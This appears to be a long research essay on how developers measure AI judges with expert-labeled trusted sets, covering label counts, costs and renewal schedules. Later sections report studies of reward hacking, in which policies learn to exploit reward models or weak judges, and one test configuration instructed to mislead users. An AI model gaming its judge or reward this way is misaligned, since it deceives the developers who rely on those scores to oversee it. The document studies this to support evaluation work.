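The total cost of a renewal depends on the number of labels as well as the price of each one. Only wrong outputs help measure a judge's false acceptance rate, so if a policy starts to err an eighth as often, experts must label eight times as many outputs to find the same number of errors. Automated judging can reduce the number of labels needed to measure the policy's own success rate, but at most by half if the judge is no better at judging than the policy is at its task.

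### How many wrong outputs are enough?

Suppose experts find n wrong outputs in a random sample and the judge passes a share f of them. The standard error of that share, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is √(f(1 − f)/n). Turning this around gives the number of wrong outputs needed for a standard error s:

wrong outputs needed = f × (1 − f) / s²

labels needed = wrong outputs needed / policy's error rate

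To estimate a false acceptance rate of 10% with a standard error of 3 points, the developer needs 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 100 wrong outputs. The estimate would be only moderately precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 16%.

| Policy's error rate | Labels needed for 100 wrong outputs | Hours at two hours per transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 250 | 500 |
| 20% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
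| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the standard error would quadruple every number in the table. Measuring a worse judge also takes more labels. For a judge with a false acceptance rate of 40%, matching the table's standard error requires 267 wrong outputs.

When errors are rare, a small labeled set can give a badly misleading estimate of how often a judge misses them. If a policy errs 5% of the time, 200 labeled outputs will include about 10 wrong ones. A judge that passes 10% of wrong outputs would still catch all 10 about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and appear to miss no errors.

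Comparing two trusted sets is harder still, because both contain sampling error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a standard formula for the smallest difference such a comparison will detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 × √2 × the standard error of each estimate. With standard errors of 3 points, this is about 12 points. A developer with 100 wrong outputs in each set would often miss a rise in false acceptance from 10% to 20%.

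Whether a developer needs this much precision depends on how they use the false acceptance rate. If they use it only to correct the policy's pass rate, an error in it matters less as the policy improves. For a judge that passes 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, a 3-point error in the false acceptance rate shifts the corrected success rate by 1.4 points when the policy errs 40% of the time, but by less than 0.2 points when it errs 5% of the time. A developer who only wants to know the success rate to within a point or two needs far fewer than 2,000 labels.

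A developer who uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward needs to know the judge's false acceptance rate, because training can lead the model to produce more of the wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

### Can experts label only the suspicious outputs?

If wrong outputs are rare, it seems wasteful to have experts read a random sample. A developer could run a second checker, such as another model or extra tests, and have experts label a larger share of the outputs it flags than of the rest.

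Suppose a policy has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. The second checker flags 1,000 outputs, including 400 of the wrong ones. Experts label 400 of the flagged outputs and 600 of the other 9,000. They should find about 167 wrong outputs, compared with 50 in a random sample of 1,000.

But the raw result is biased, because when an error looks suspicious to one checker, another is more likely to catch it. Suppose the judge passes 5% of the flagged wrong outputs and 30% of the unflagged ones, so that its overall false acceptance rate is 10% (50 of 500). The experts find about 160 flagged wrong outputs, eight of which the judge passed, and about seven unflagged ones, two of which it passed. The false acceptance rate therefore appears to be 6% (10 of 167).

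The developer can remove the bias by weighting each labeled output by the inverse of its chance of selection. Experts labeled two in five of the flagged outputs, so each counts as 2.5. They labeled one in 15 of the others, so each counts as 15:

(8 × 2.5 + 2 × 15) / (160 × 2.5 + 6.67 × 15) = 50 / 500 = 10%

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighting, as do Landesberg and Narayan. The weighting works only if every output has some chance of being selected and the developer knows that chance. If experts label only flagged outputs, no weighting can recover the errors the checker missed.

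Weighting may not make the estimate more precise. In the example, the estimate depends heavily on the two unflagged false acceptances, and finding one more would raise it from 10% to 13%. Its standard error is 4.1 points, barely below the 4.2 points from 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, although the experts found more than three times as many errors. If the judge had passed flagged and unflagged errors equally often, the standard error would have been 3.0 points, as good as with 2,000 random labels. Oversampling saves the most labels when the second checker finds the errors that the judge misses, so a checker that resembles the judge is a poor choice.

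### How can judge scores stretch a small set of labels?

A developer can't learn a judge's false acceptance rate from the judge's own scores. But those scores can help measure the policy's success rate through a method called prediction-powered inference. The developer averages the judge's scores on a large number of outputs, then corrects that average using the judge's errors on a small random sample that experts have labeled:

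estimated success rate = average judge score on unlabeled outputs + average of (expert label − judge score) on labeled outputs

For example, suppose the judge passes 77% of 10,000 unlabeled patches. Engineers label 200 more and pass 74% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate was four points too high on the labeled patches, so subtracting four points from 77% gives an estimate of 73%.

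This method needs only the average difference between judge and expert, whereas the older correction formula uses the judge's two acceptance rates. That usually makes it more precise, but the labels must come from the outputs the developer wants to measure. Landesberg and Narayan compared the older formula with their own related method, which converts the judge's numerical scores into predicted labels. On 9,999 pairs of chatbot replies, their method gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower. But when they changed the share of right answers in the labeled set to 30% or 70% and left it at about 51% in the test data, their method was wrong by 14 points, while the older formula remained almost unbiased. A developer who reuses labels from a weaker policy's outputs has the same mismatch.

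Prediction-powered inference saves labels when the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts' labels, because the differences between them then vary little and a small sample is enough to estimate their average. If the scores are mostly noise, adding them makes the result less precise than using the expert labels alone. A refinement called power tuning avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume the developer chooses what to label without looking at earlier labels, although newer methods relax this assumption.

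The sample efficiency factor measures the saving. It is the number of times more expert labels the developer would need for the same precision without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it has an upper limit:

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels. For pass-or-fail scores:

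ρ² = success rate × (1 − success rate) × margin² / (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))

The margin is the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates. The limit applies to every unbiased method that labels a random sample and uses pass-or-fail scores, no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

The judge in the earlier example passes 95% of working patches and 20% of faulty ones. If 76% of the patches work, ρ² is 0.58 and the factor is at most 2.4, so 200 expert labels are worth up to about 475. In the example where the judge passed 40% of the new version's faulty patches and 67% of the patches worked, ρ² falls to 0.38 and the factor to 1.6. The developer would then need about 50% more expert labels to get the same benefit.

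### Why does the judge help less as the policy improves?

The saving shrinks even if the judge keeps accepting the same share of right outputs and the same share of wrong ones. The table below shows the limit when those shares stay at 95% and 10%.

| Policy's success rate | Judge's agreement with the truth | Largest possible sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.0% | 3.7 |
| 80% | 94.0% | 3.1 |
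| 90% | 94.5% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 94.8% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 95.0% | 1.1 |

Agreement rises slightly from row to row, but the saving almost disappears because most of the judge's rejections become mistakes. When the policy succeeds 60% of the time, the judge rejects 39 of every 100 outputs, and 36 of those outputs are wrong. At 99%, it rejects about six, and only one of those outputs is wrong.

Dorner and colleagues generalize this pattern: if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy succeeds, the factor can't exceed two. Suppose the policy errs on five outputs in 100 and the judge also makes five mistakes. The most useful such judge rejects all five wrong outputs and, by mistake, five right ones. Half the outputs it rejects are then right, so experts still have to settle a lot of uncertainty. The factor in this best case is 1.9, and it approaches two as both error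 rates approach zero.

The limit is higher if the judge is better at judging than the policy is at its task. According to a more general version of the proof, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of four, and one that makes a quarter as many can reduce it by at most a factor of eight.

A judge can agree with the truth on most outputs without reducing the number of expert labels needed. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that rejects 5% of outputs at random agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate is exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are wrong. High agreement also doesn't justify trusting a judge without correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a success rate by up to 10 points, so it could put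 two policies in the wrong order even if their true success rates differ by almost 20 points.

A better policy needs fewer labels for a fixed standard error in percentage points. Without a judge, measuring a 60% success rate with a standard error of 3 points takes 267 labels, while measuring a 95% rate takes 53. But 3 points is more than half of a 5% error rate, so 53 labels could barely show whether errors had doubled.

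If the developer instead wants a standard error of one-tenth of the error rate, the number of labels needed rises from 150 at 60% success to 1,900 at 95%. The judge from the table could reduce the 150 to about 41, but the 1,900 only to about 1,120. The number of labels therefore grows 28-fold with the judge, compared with 13-fold without it, because the judge saves a larger share of the labels when the policy is worse.

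### How much did judges save in practice?

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations on two benchmarks, using models released by mid-2024. The first benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge answered each question itself and marked the policy's answer correct if the two matched, so judging was as hard as doing the task.

On MMLU, the largest possible reduction in labels stayed below a factor of two, and often far below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a weaker model to which the proof does not apply. The savings grew when Dorner and colleagues used the judge's probability for each answer instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, slightly exceeding a factor of two for Llama-3-70B but remaining below two for the strongest models.

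The second benchmark, MT-Bench, has experts decide which of two chatbot replies is better. GPT-4 judged six models in the experts' place. Its judgments nearly doubled the effective number of expert labels for some models, but never fully doubled it. These results are best cases that assume an unlimited number of judged outputs. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the judge's scores rarely added the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

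Newer judges do not necessarily save more labels on this kind of comparison. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between chatbot replies 68.34% of the time. If each reply wins about half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ² is 0.13 and the factor is at most 1.16, so 100 labels would be worth at most 116. Part of the disagreement may come from people's differing tastes rather than the judge's mistakes, but either way it limits the savings for a developer who wants to predict people's choices. To try to increase the savings, the paper trains a classifier to find the comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people.

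### Is judging easier than doing?

The factor-of-two limit assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could save more expert labels on tasks where judging is much easier than producing the output, and mathematical proof seems a good candidate.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well six models could judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems, using three sets of proofs graded by human experts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, scored 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7%. This 11.1-point gap is much smaller than the lead frontier models have in solving such problems.

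The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Some repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, while others supplied a missing argument themselves and didn't report the gap. Naik and colleagues reduced these mistakes by running each proof through 12 prompts and accepting it only if at least eight verdicts were favorable. On one of the three sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

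Checking proofs seems easier than writing them, but the checkers still may not save many labels. The estimates below come from putting the published accuracies into the formula for the limit and assuming that each checker errs equally often on right and wrong proofs.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Largest factor if half the proofs are right | Largest factor if nine in ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
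| Qwen3.5-35B, ordinary prompts | 76.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, 12 prompts, one set of proofs | 85.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

To cut the number of expert labels tenfold when the policy is right 90% of the time, an automated judge would need a balanced accuracy of about 99%. Newer models may come closer to that, at least on competition problems. But the policy's remaining errors may also become harder to detect, and the reduction in labels depends on both the judge's ability and the difficulty of the errors.

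Improving the checker also requires expert labels. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts on 200 graded proofs and chose the final combination using 400 more. If the prompts keep working, a developer can reuse them for many renewals without labeling more proofs to tune them. Results varied widely with the wording. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs.

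Another exception is a judge trained specifically for the task. This requires plenty of training data, which is least likely to exist for new and difficult work. A developer could also combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) finds that keeping all the available judges and learning from labeled data how much to trust each one is usually better than keeping only the most accurate. Even a judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is useful, because the developer can reverse its verdicts and be right 70% of the time.

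On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 comparisons, a weighted panel of 174 judges had less than half the prediction loss of the best five (0.006 compared with 0.013). Such a low loss means the panel was almost always right and confident, which is unlikely on a frontier policy's subtlest errors. The method also used half of each benchmark's labels to learn the weights, which could become outdated when the policy changes.

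Stratified sampling, which divides the outputs into groups and samples from each, offers a smaller gain. A judge that is weaker than the policy overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and found that GPT-4, when judging two stronger models, did not cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two in any subject. Even when stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects for one judge and one subject for the other.

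### What share of outputs should experts label?

Because a judge is cheap, a developer can have it score many more outputs than experts label. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the share that experts should label to get the most precise estimate for a given budget:

share to label = √[(judge's price / expert's price) × judge error / (label variance − judge error)]

Judge error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's label. For pass-or-fail labels, label variance is the success rate times the failure rate. Experts should label a smaller share as their price rises, but the share falls more slowly than the price rises because the formula uses the square root of the price.

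If the judge error is half the label variance, an expert label costs $100 and a judge score costs $1, the share is √0.01, or 10%. The next table shows the cost of matching the precision of 1,000 expert labels, before and after the expert's price quadruples. These are illustrative calculations from the rule, not results that Angelopoulos and colleagues report.

| | Expert label costs $100 | Expert label costs $400 |
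|---|---|---|
| Share that experts label | 10% | 5% |
| Outputs that the judge scores | 5,500 | 10,500 |
| Expert labels | 550 | 525 |
| Total cost with the judge | $60,500 | $220,500 |
| Cost of 1,000 labels without the judge | $100,000 | $400,000 |

At the lower price, the judge saves about 40% of the budget. When the expert's price quadruples, the share of outputs that experts label halves, but the developer needs nearly twice as many outputs for the same precision. The number of expert labels therefore hardly changes, and the total cost rises about 3.6 times. Even a free judge could not reduce the number of expert labels below 500 in this example. The saving falls to about 13% if a judge score costs a tenth as much as an expert label.

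When the judge's error is about as large as the label variance or larger, the rule is to label everything and ignore the judge. This can happen with a judge that seems accurate. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, the label variance is 0.0475. A judge that passes 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones errs on 5.25% of outputs, so its error is 0.0525 and its raw verdicts would add more noise than information. To benefit from them, the developer first has to convert each verdict into a probability, such as the share of rejected outputs that are actually wrong, and needs expert labels to estimate it.

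### Can experts concentrate on the outputs the judge finds hard?

The developer can save more by having experts label the outputs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. Under the optimal rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance of labeling an output rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If the judge is four times as likely to be wrong about one patch as about another, experts label the first twice as often, until the chance of labeling it reaches 100%. As before, weighting each label by the inverse of its selection chance removes the bias.

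In one test on comparisons between two chatbots, this approach needed only about 40% of the usual budget. But the "expert" label was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluations, not a person's judgment, and the cheap judge was a smaller Google model trained to predict Gemini's labels. A human expert's judgments would probably be harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, concentrating on difficult outputs was only slightly better than labeling a fixed share at random, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied little and predicted its mistakes poorly.

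The developer must also learn where the judge is likely to err. Angelopoulos and colleagues either took this information from a related dataset or labeled all of the first 200 outputs. Those labels still count toward the result, but they reduce the saving in a small renewal.

A developer can safely use an old trusted set to decide which outputs experts label next. If the judge's mistakes have changed since the last renewal, experts will label some of the wrong outputs and the estimate will be less precise. But it will not be biased, because the correction uses new labels and the known probability that each output was selected. Using the old labels to correct the new policy's score, however, can produce a large error.

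### Can several policies share one set of labels?

Developers often compare several policies at once, such as different versions of one model. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them, one set of expert labels can correct its scores for every version. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for dividing the budget in this case. For one policy, it is:

expert labels / judged outputs = √(judge's price / expert's price) × √(label uncertainty / judging uncertainty)

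The second square root compares the uncertainty from the limited number of labels with the uncertainty from the limited number of judged outputs, after adjusting for the number of each.

One example used 50 expert labels and 1,000 judged outputs, a ratio of 5%, and the judge cost about one-sixteenth as much per output as the expert. The rule gives an optimal ratio of about 17%. A simpler check is to compare the labels' share of spending with their share of the uncertainty, which should be equal. The labels took about 44% of the budget but accounted for about 90% of the uncertainty, so more of the budget should have gone to labels.

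The optimal number of labels per judged prompt rises with the square root of the number of policies. With four policies, the developer should buy twice as many labels as for one, which halves the labeling cost per policy. This saves money when many versions appear together, but it depends on the judge's errors being similar for all of them.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five configurations of Llama models, each of which answered the same 4,961 prompts. With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly and cost one-fourteenth as much as labeling everything. The evidence for human labeling is indirect, because GPT-5 supplied the "expert" labels. Part of the ranking was also easy, because one configuration was instructed to confuse and mislead users, and it appears in four of the ten pairs.

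Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking that shared labels are valid by labeling another 50 to 200 outputs from each policy and testing whether the corrected scores are right on average. Three of the four other configurations passed. The misleading one failed because the method overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini also failed the check when it judged its own outputs.

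These checks can require more labels than the shared set. In the Llama test, the shared set contained about 250 labels, while checking the other four policies would take 200 to 800. Counting the labels used for checks would reduce the saving from 14-fold to between 10-fold and 12-fold, which is still large when a judge score costs a sixteenth as much as a label.

A small check would also often miss errors in the corrected scores. In the coding example where the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 40%, scores corrected with the old labels would overstate the new version's success rate by about six points. A check with 50 labels would detect that error only about 22% of the time, and one with 200 would detect it about two-thirds of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 280 new labels from that version alone.

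## How often can a trusted set be renewed on a given budget?

Renewing a trusted set of 300 agent transcripts costs about $64,000 and takes ten part-time experts about three weeks. A large AI company can pay for that every month, so it is limited by how many hours its experts can work. A small research group with $100,000 a year can afford only one renewal a year. How often either should renew the set depends on how quickly the labels become outdated, which few developers have measured.

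### Money and hours set separate ceilings

The number of renewals per year can't exceed the lower of two ceilings:

budget ceiling = yearly budget / cost per renewal

hours ceiling = expert hours available per year / hours per renewal

Suppose each transcript takes 115 person-minutes, midway between the two TRAIL averages, and experts earn $111 an hour, the average on Mercor's website. Labeling 300 transcripts then takes 575 hours and costs about $64,000. Ten experts who each work 20 hours a week finish in 2.9 weeks. If the policy errs 5% of the time and the developer wants 100 wrong outputs, experts must label 2,000 transcripts, which takes the same team 19 weeks and costs about $425,000.

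| Yearly budget | 300 transcripts: budget ceiling | 300 transcripts: hours ceiling | 2,000 transcripts: budget ceiling | 2,000 transcripts: hours ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| $1 million | 15.7 | 18 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| $10 million | 157 | 18 | 23.5 | 2.7 |

The budget and the experts' available hours each limit how often the set can be renewed. A larger set lowers both limits in the same proportion, so its size doesn't affect which one is tighter. The budget is the tighter limit when it is less than the yearly pay of all the available experts, which is $1.15 million for this team (10,400 hours at $111 an hour).

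A laboratory with $10 million could raise the limit on expert hours by hiring more people, but it would need 87 such experts to spend the whole budget. It could probably find 87 software engineers, but no amount of pay would find 87 experts in a branch of mathematics where only five people can follow the proofs.

These figures leave out the fixed cost and the supplier's margin. At the client price of $152 an hour estimated earlier, 300 transcripts cost about $87,000, and the small group has little left after one renewal.

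### What interval costs least?

A developer who renews the trusted set as often as possible may spend more on new labels than they would have lost by keeping stale ones. The best renewal interval balances these two costs.

Let C be the cost of a renewal and T the number of weeks between renewals. Suppose the harm from stale labels grows steadily, so that a set t weeks old costs the developer δt dollars a week. Over one interval the harm adds up to δT²/2, or δT/2 per week on average. Adding the cost of renewal, also spread over the interval, gives:

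average weekly cost = C / T + δT / 2

The cost is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + δ/2, is zero:

T = √(2C / δ)

If C is $64,000 and the harm grows by $2,000 a week every week, T is √64, or 8 weeks.

| Interval | Renewals, per week | Average harm, per week | Total, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $32,000 | $2,000 | $34,000 |
| 4 weeks | $16,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 weeks | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
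| 16 weeks | $4,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| 32 weeks | $2,000 | $32,000 | $34,000 |

A rough guess at δ is good enough to start with. Because of the square root, a developer who misjudges δ by a factor of four gets an interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total by only 25%.

If a renewal costs four times as much, the best interval doubles to 16 weeks. Each week, the developer then spends twice as much on labeling and loses twice as much to stale labels. Rising label prices therefore cause losses that the labeling budget doesn't include.

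The formula assumes that labels are ready as soon as the developer orders them, but the policy keeps changing while experts read. A delay of L weeks makes every label L weeks older and adds δL to the weekly cost, whatever the interval. For 2,000 transcripts, the best interval is about 21 weeks and the formula gives a cost of about $41,000 a week, but the 19-week delay adds $38,000 a week. Using twenty experts instead of ten would halve the delay without adding labeling hours, although the developer would have to recruit and train the extra ten.

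### How can a developer estimate δ?

Nobody appears to have published a value of δ for a trusted set. A developer can estimate it from three quantities:

δ = weekly rise in the judge's error rate × outputs judged per week × cost of a wrong verdict

If the error rate rises by one percentage point a week, the judge scores 200,000 outputs a week and each wrong verdict costs $1, δ is $2,000. The developer knows how many outputs the judge scores, and can estimate the rise in errors by having experts label a small sample of current outputs every few weeks and counting how often the judge disagrees with the experts. The cost of a wrong verdict is the hardest to estimate, because it may be close to zero for a score on an internal chart and very high for a reward that reinforces bad behavior in the policy.

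Research on when to retrain ordinary machine-learning models weighs the same costs. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes the cost of retraining from the cost of staleness, meaning the performance lost by keeping a model trained on old data. It also warns against retraining every time the data change. For example, if studio apartment prices have changed but users ask only about mansions, retraining will hardly improve the answers.

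*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) reduces the decision to a single ratio:

α = cost of retraining / (cost of an error × predictions per period)

For the trusted set in the example, α is $64,000 / ($1 × 200,000), or 0.32. The weekly reductions in the judge's error rate from a renewal must therefore add up to 32 percentage points, such as four points in each of eight weeks. A renewal can do that only if the developer uses the new labels to repair the judge or correct its scores.

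### Do labels go stale at a steady rate?

Some of the best published measurements come from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained reward models to predict their choices. It then tested each reward model on four batches of labels, including batches collected after the model was trained. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

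| Latest labels in training | Sept. 23, 2024 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Oct. 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Nov. 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Dec. 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's performance seems to have dropped suddenly rather than steadily. It lost about 15 points on a batch dated 25 days later, then almost nothing over the following ten weeks. On conversations that annotators themselves held with the model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3% on the next batch, which is about chance.

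The numbers don't transfer directly to a trusted set. They measure how well a reward model trained on old labels predicts new ones, not how often a judge errs. The batches may also differ in their users and topics, not just in the policy version. If Meta tested a reward model on some of its training pairs, part of the drop reflects memorization.

If harm comes all at once, the square-root formula no longer applies. Suppose a new version of the policy appears every seven weeks and immediately makes the old labels useless. The developer should renew right after each version if useless labels cost more than about $9,100 a week ($64,000 / 7). Otherwise it should not renew on that schedule. Renewing shortly before a new version would waste most of the money.

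Heavy training against a judge can also make the judge less reliable. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained an image generator using its own ability to interpret images as the judge. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between a frozen copy of this judge and an outside panel of three automated scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 (1 would mean the same ranking). The images still looked coherent but matched the instructions less well. For example, a white truck became a van.

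Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge every 2,000 training steps on labels it had produced itself. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. A developer who has the judge label its own trusted set to save money would risk the same decline.

Lighter training may leave the labels mostly accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a program regenerated a model's training labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps to match its current behavior. The model's responses changed too little over about 250 steps for this to help, and regenerating the labels made training take 25% to 60% longer. Using human experts to renew the labels would have been far more wasteful.

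The quality of the judge matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. The policy's quality peaked at step 200 with the weak judge but kept improving to the end of training with the strong one. Throughout training, the panel considered 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credits wrong for medical questions and 19% to 28% for science, with no upward trend.

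Calendar time alone is therefore a poor guide to when to renew a trusted set. A developer should renew it sooner after heavy training against a weak judge than after light training or training against a strong judge. A better judge could offset part of its cost by allowing longer intervals between renewals.

### How often have developers collected new labels?

Developers once collected new labels every week. Anthropic described doing this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers compared replies from the latest models, and Anthropic used their choices to update its reward models and policies. The newer models produced more high-quality replies, from which the reward models could learn finer distinctions. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly schedule as typical of this kind of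 training.

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches. In later batches, annotators more often rated the two replies as nearly equal, because the model had improved and both were good. The conversations also became longer, partly because Meta asked for more exchanges in each.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons, giving annotators harder prompts as the model improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, but when it trained the policy directly on comparisons, it used only the latest batches.

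The character model in *CharacterFlywheel* went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The four batches in the table are 25 to 41 days apart. This record is unusually detailed for a recent commercial model, but the model is for entertainment, where annotators can judge a reply quickly.

Little comparable information exists for the leading general-purpose models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It adds that nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models' training data is split between human and AI preferences. Information on how often developers renew their trusted sets is even harder to find.

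Collecting training labels every week also doesn't show that a developer could renew a trusted set that often. Crowdworkers could compare two chat replies quickly, but a million labels at 115 minutes each would take 1.9 million hours.

Training can also tolerate noisier labels than measurement can, so labels that are good enough to train a reward model may be too noisy for a trusted set. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison, then trained reward models either on the unanimous labels or on one randomly chosen label per comparison. Both models were right on about 71% of unanimous test comparisons, up from 67% before training. On test comparisons with a single random label, their accuracy was between 59% and 60%, almost the same as before training. A developer who had tested only on single labels might have concluded that the training did nothing.

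### What did each new round of labels add?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested under controlled conditions whether repeated labeling reduces reward hacking, which they call overoptimization. Labeling the policy's latest outputs should help, because the reward model can learn what is wrong with them.

The policy was Pythia-410m, a small language model. A much larger reward model with 7 billion parameters played the part of the human labelers, so the researchers could measure "true" quality at any time. Each of four rounds had the same steps:

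1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The simulated labeler chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from the choices.
4. The policy trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds. After the first round, true scores fell below zero for policies that had moved far from their starting point. After four rounds, the versions that restarted the policy from its original state each round had positive true scores even at that distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores also narrowed with every round. But each round helped less than the one before, and for most versions the gains had begun to level off after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the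 fourth.

Reward models trained on the labels from every round did better than those trained on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Old labels are therefore worth keeping for training.

In runs where each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover. Its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new labels. The harm from renewing late can therefore persist after the renewal, and the interval formula does not account for this.

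A developer may need more than three renewals, even though the gains faded in this experiment. In the most successful version, the policy returned to the same starting point each time and answered the same kinds of instruction, so the reward model had less to learn each round. A commercial policy keeps gaining abilities and receives harder tasks. The simulated labeler also judged every output equally well, whereas people find a stronger model's errors harder to see. The experiment suggests that renewals can become less frequent if the policy and its tasks stop changing.

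### How does an eight-week interval compare with the pace of new models?

Epoch AI ranks language models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so there would be fewer lead changes if only clear improvements counted.

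This ranking measures competition between companies, but a developer needs new labels when its own policy changes. The release dates in Epoch's data give a more relevant number, which is similar. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in five numbered steps over 37 weeks, or about seven weeks per step. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in three steps over 26 weeks, or almost nine weeks per step.

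The eight-week interval in the example is therefore close to the time between versions, but only because of the assumed value of δ. Renewing 300 transcripts every seven weeks would cost about $474,000 and take 4,300 hours a year, well within the capacity of ten experts. Renewing 2,000 would cost about $3.2 million and take 28,500 hours a year, which would require 28 such experts, or 64 if each set had to be ready within three weeks of a release.

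Even then, the trusted set would cover only released versions. A policy also changes during training, when a faulty judge can do the most damage. A developer who uses the judge as a reward needs some labels from intermediate versions and can't rely on a release calendar to decide when to collect them.

### Fixed dates, a rolling sample or an alarm?

The simplest schedule is to replace the whole set on fixed dates, such as every eight weeks. The developer can book experts in advance and gets a large sample from a single version of the policy. But if a new version appears the week after a renewal, the labels will be for the old version for the remaining seven weeks.

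Alternatively, the developer can label about 38 new transcripts each week and drop the oldest 38. This costs the same $8,000 a week and takes 72 hours of work, which four part-time experts can do continuously, instead of ten working for three weeks and then waiting five. The experts also stay in practice, which may reduce calibration time.

Suppose the judge's false acceptance rate rises by one percentage point a week. Ignoring the labeling delay, an estimate from a full renewal is accurate at first and eight points too low just before the next renewal. A rolling estimate is always about four points too low. The average error is the same, but the rolling estimate avoids the larger errors late in each renewal cycle. Its labeling delay is also shorter, because experts can finish 38 transcripts within a week.

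After a sudden change, however, the rolling set adjusts slowly. If the policy errs 20% of the time, a week's labels include only seven or eight wrong outputs from a new version, which gives a developer little to base a decision on. A full renewal includes about 60, but three weeks later.

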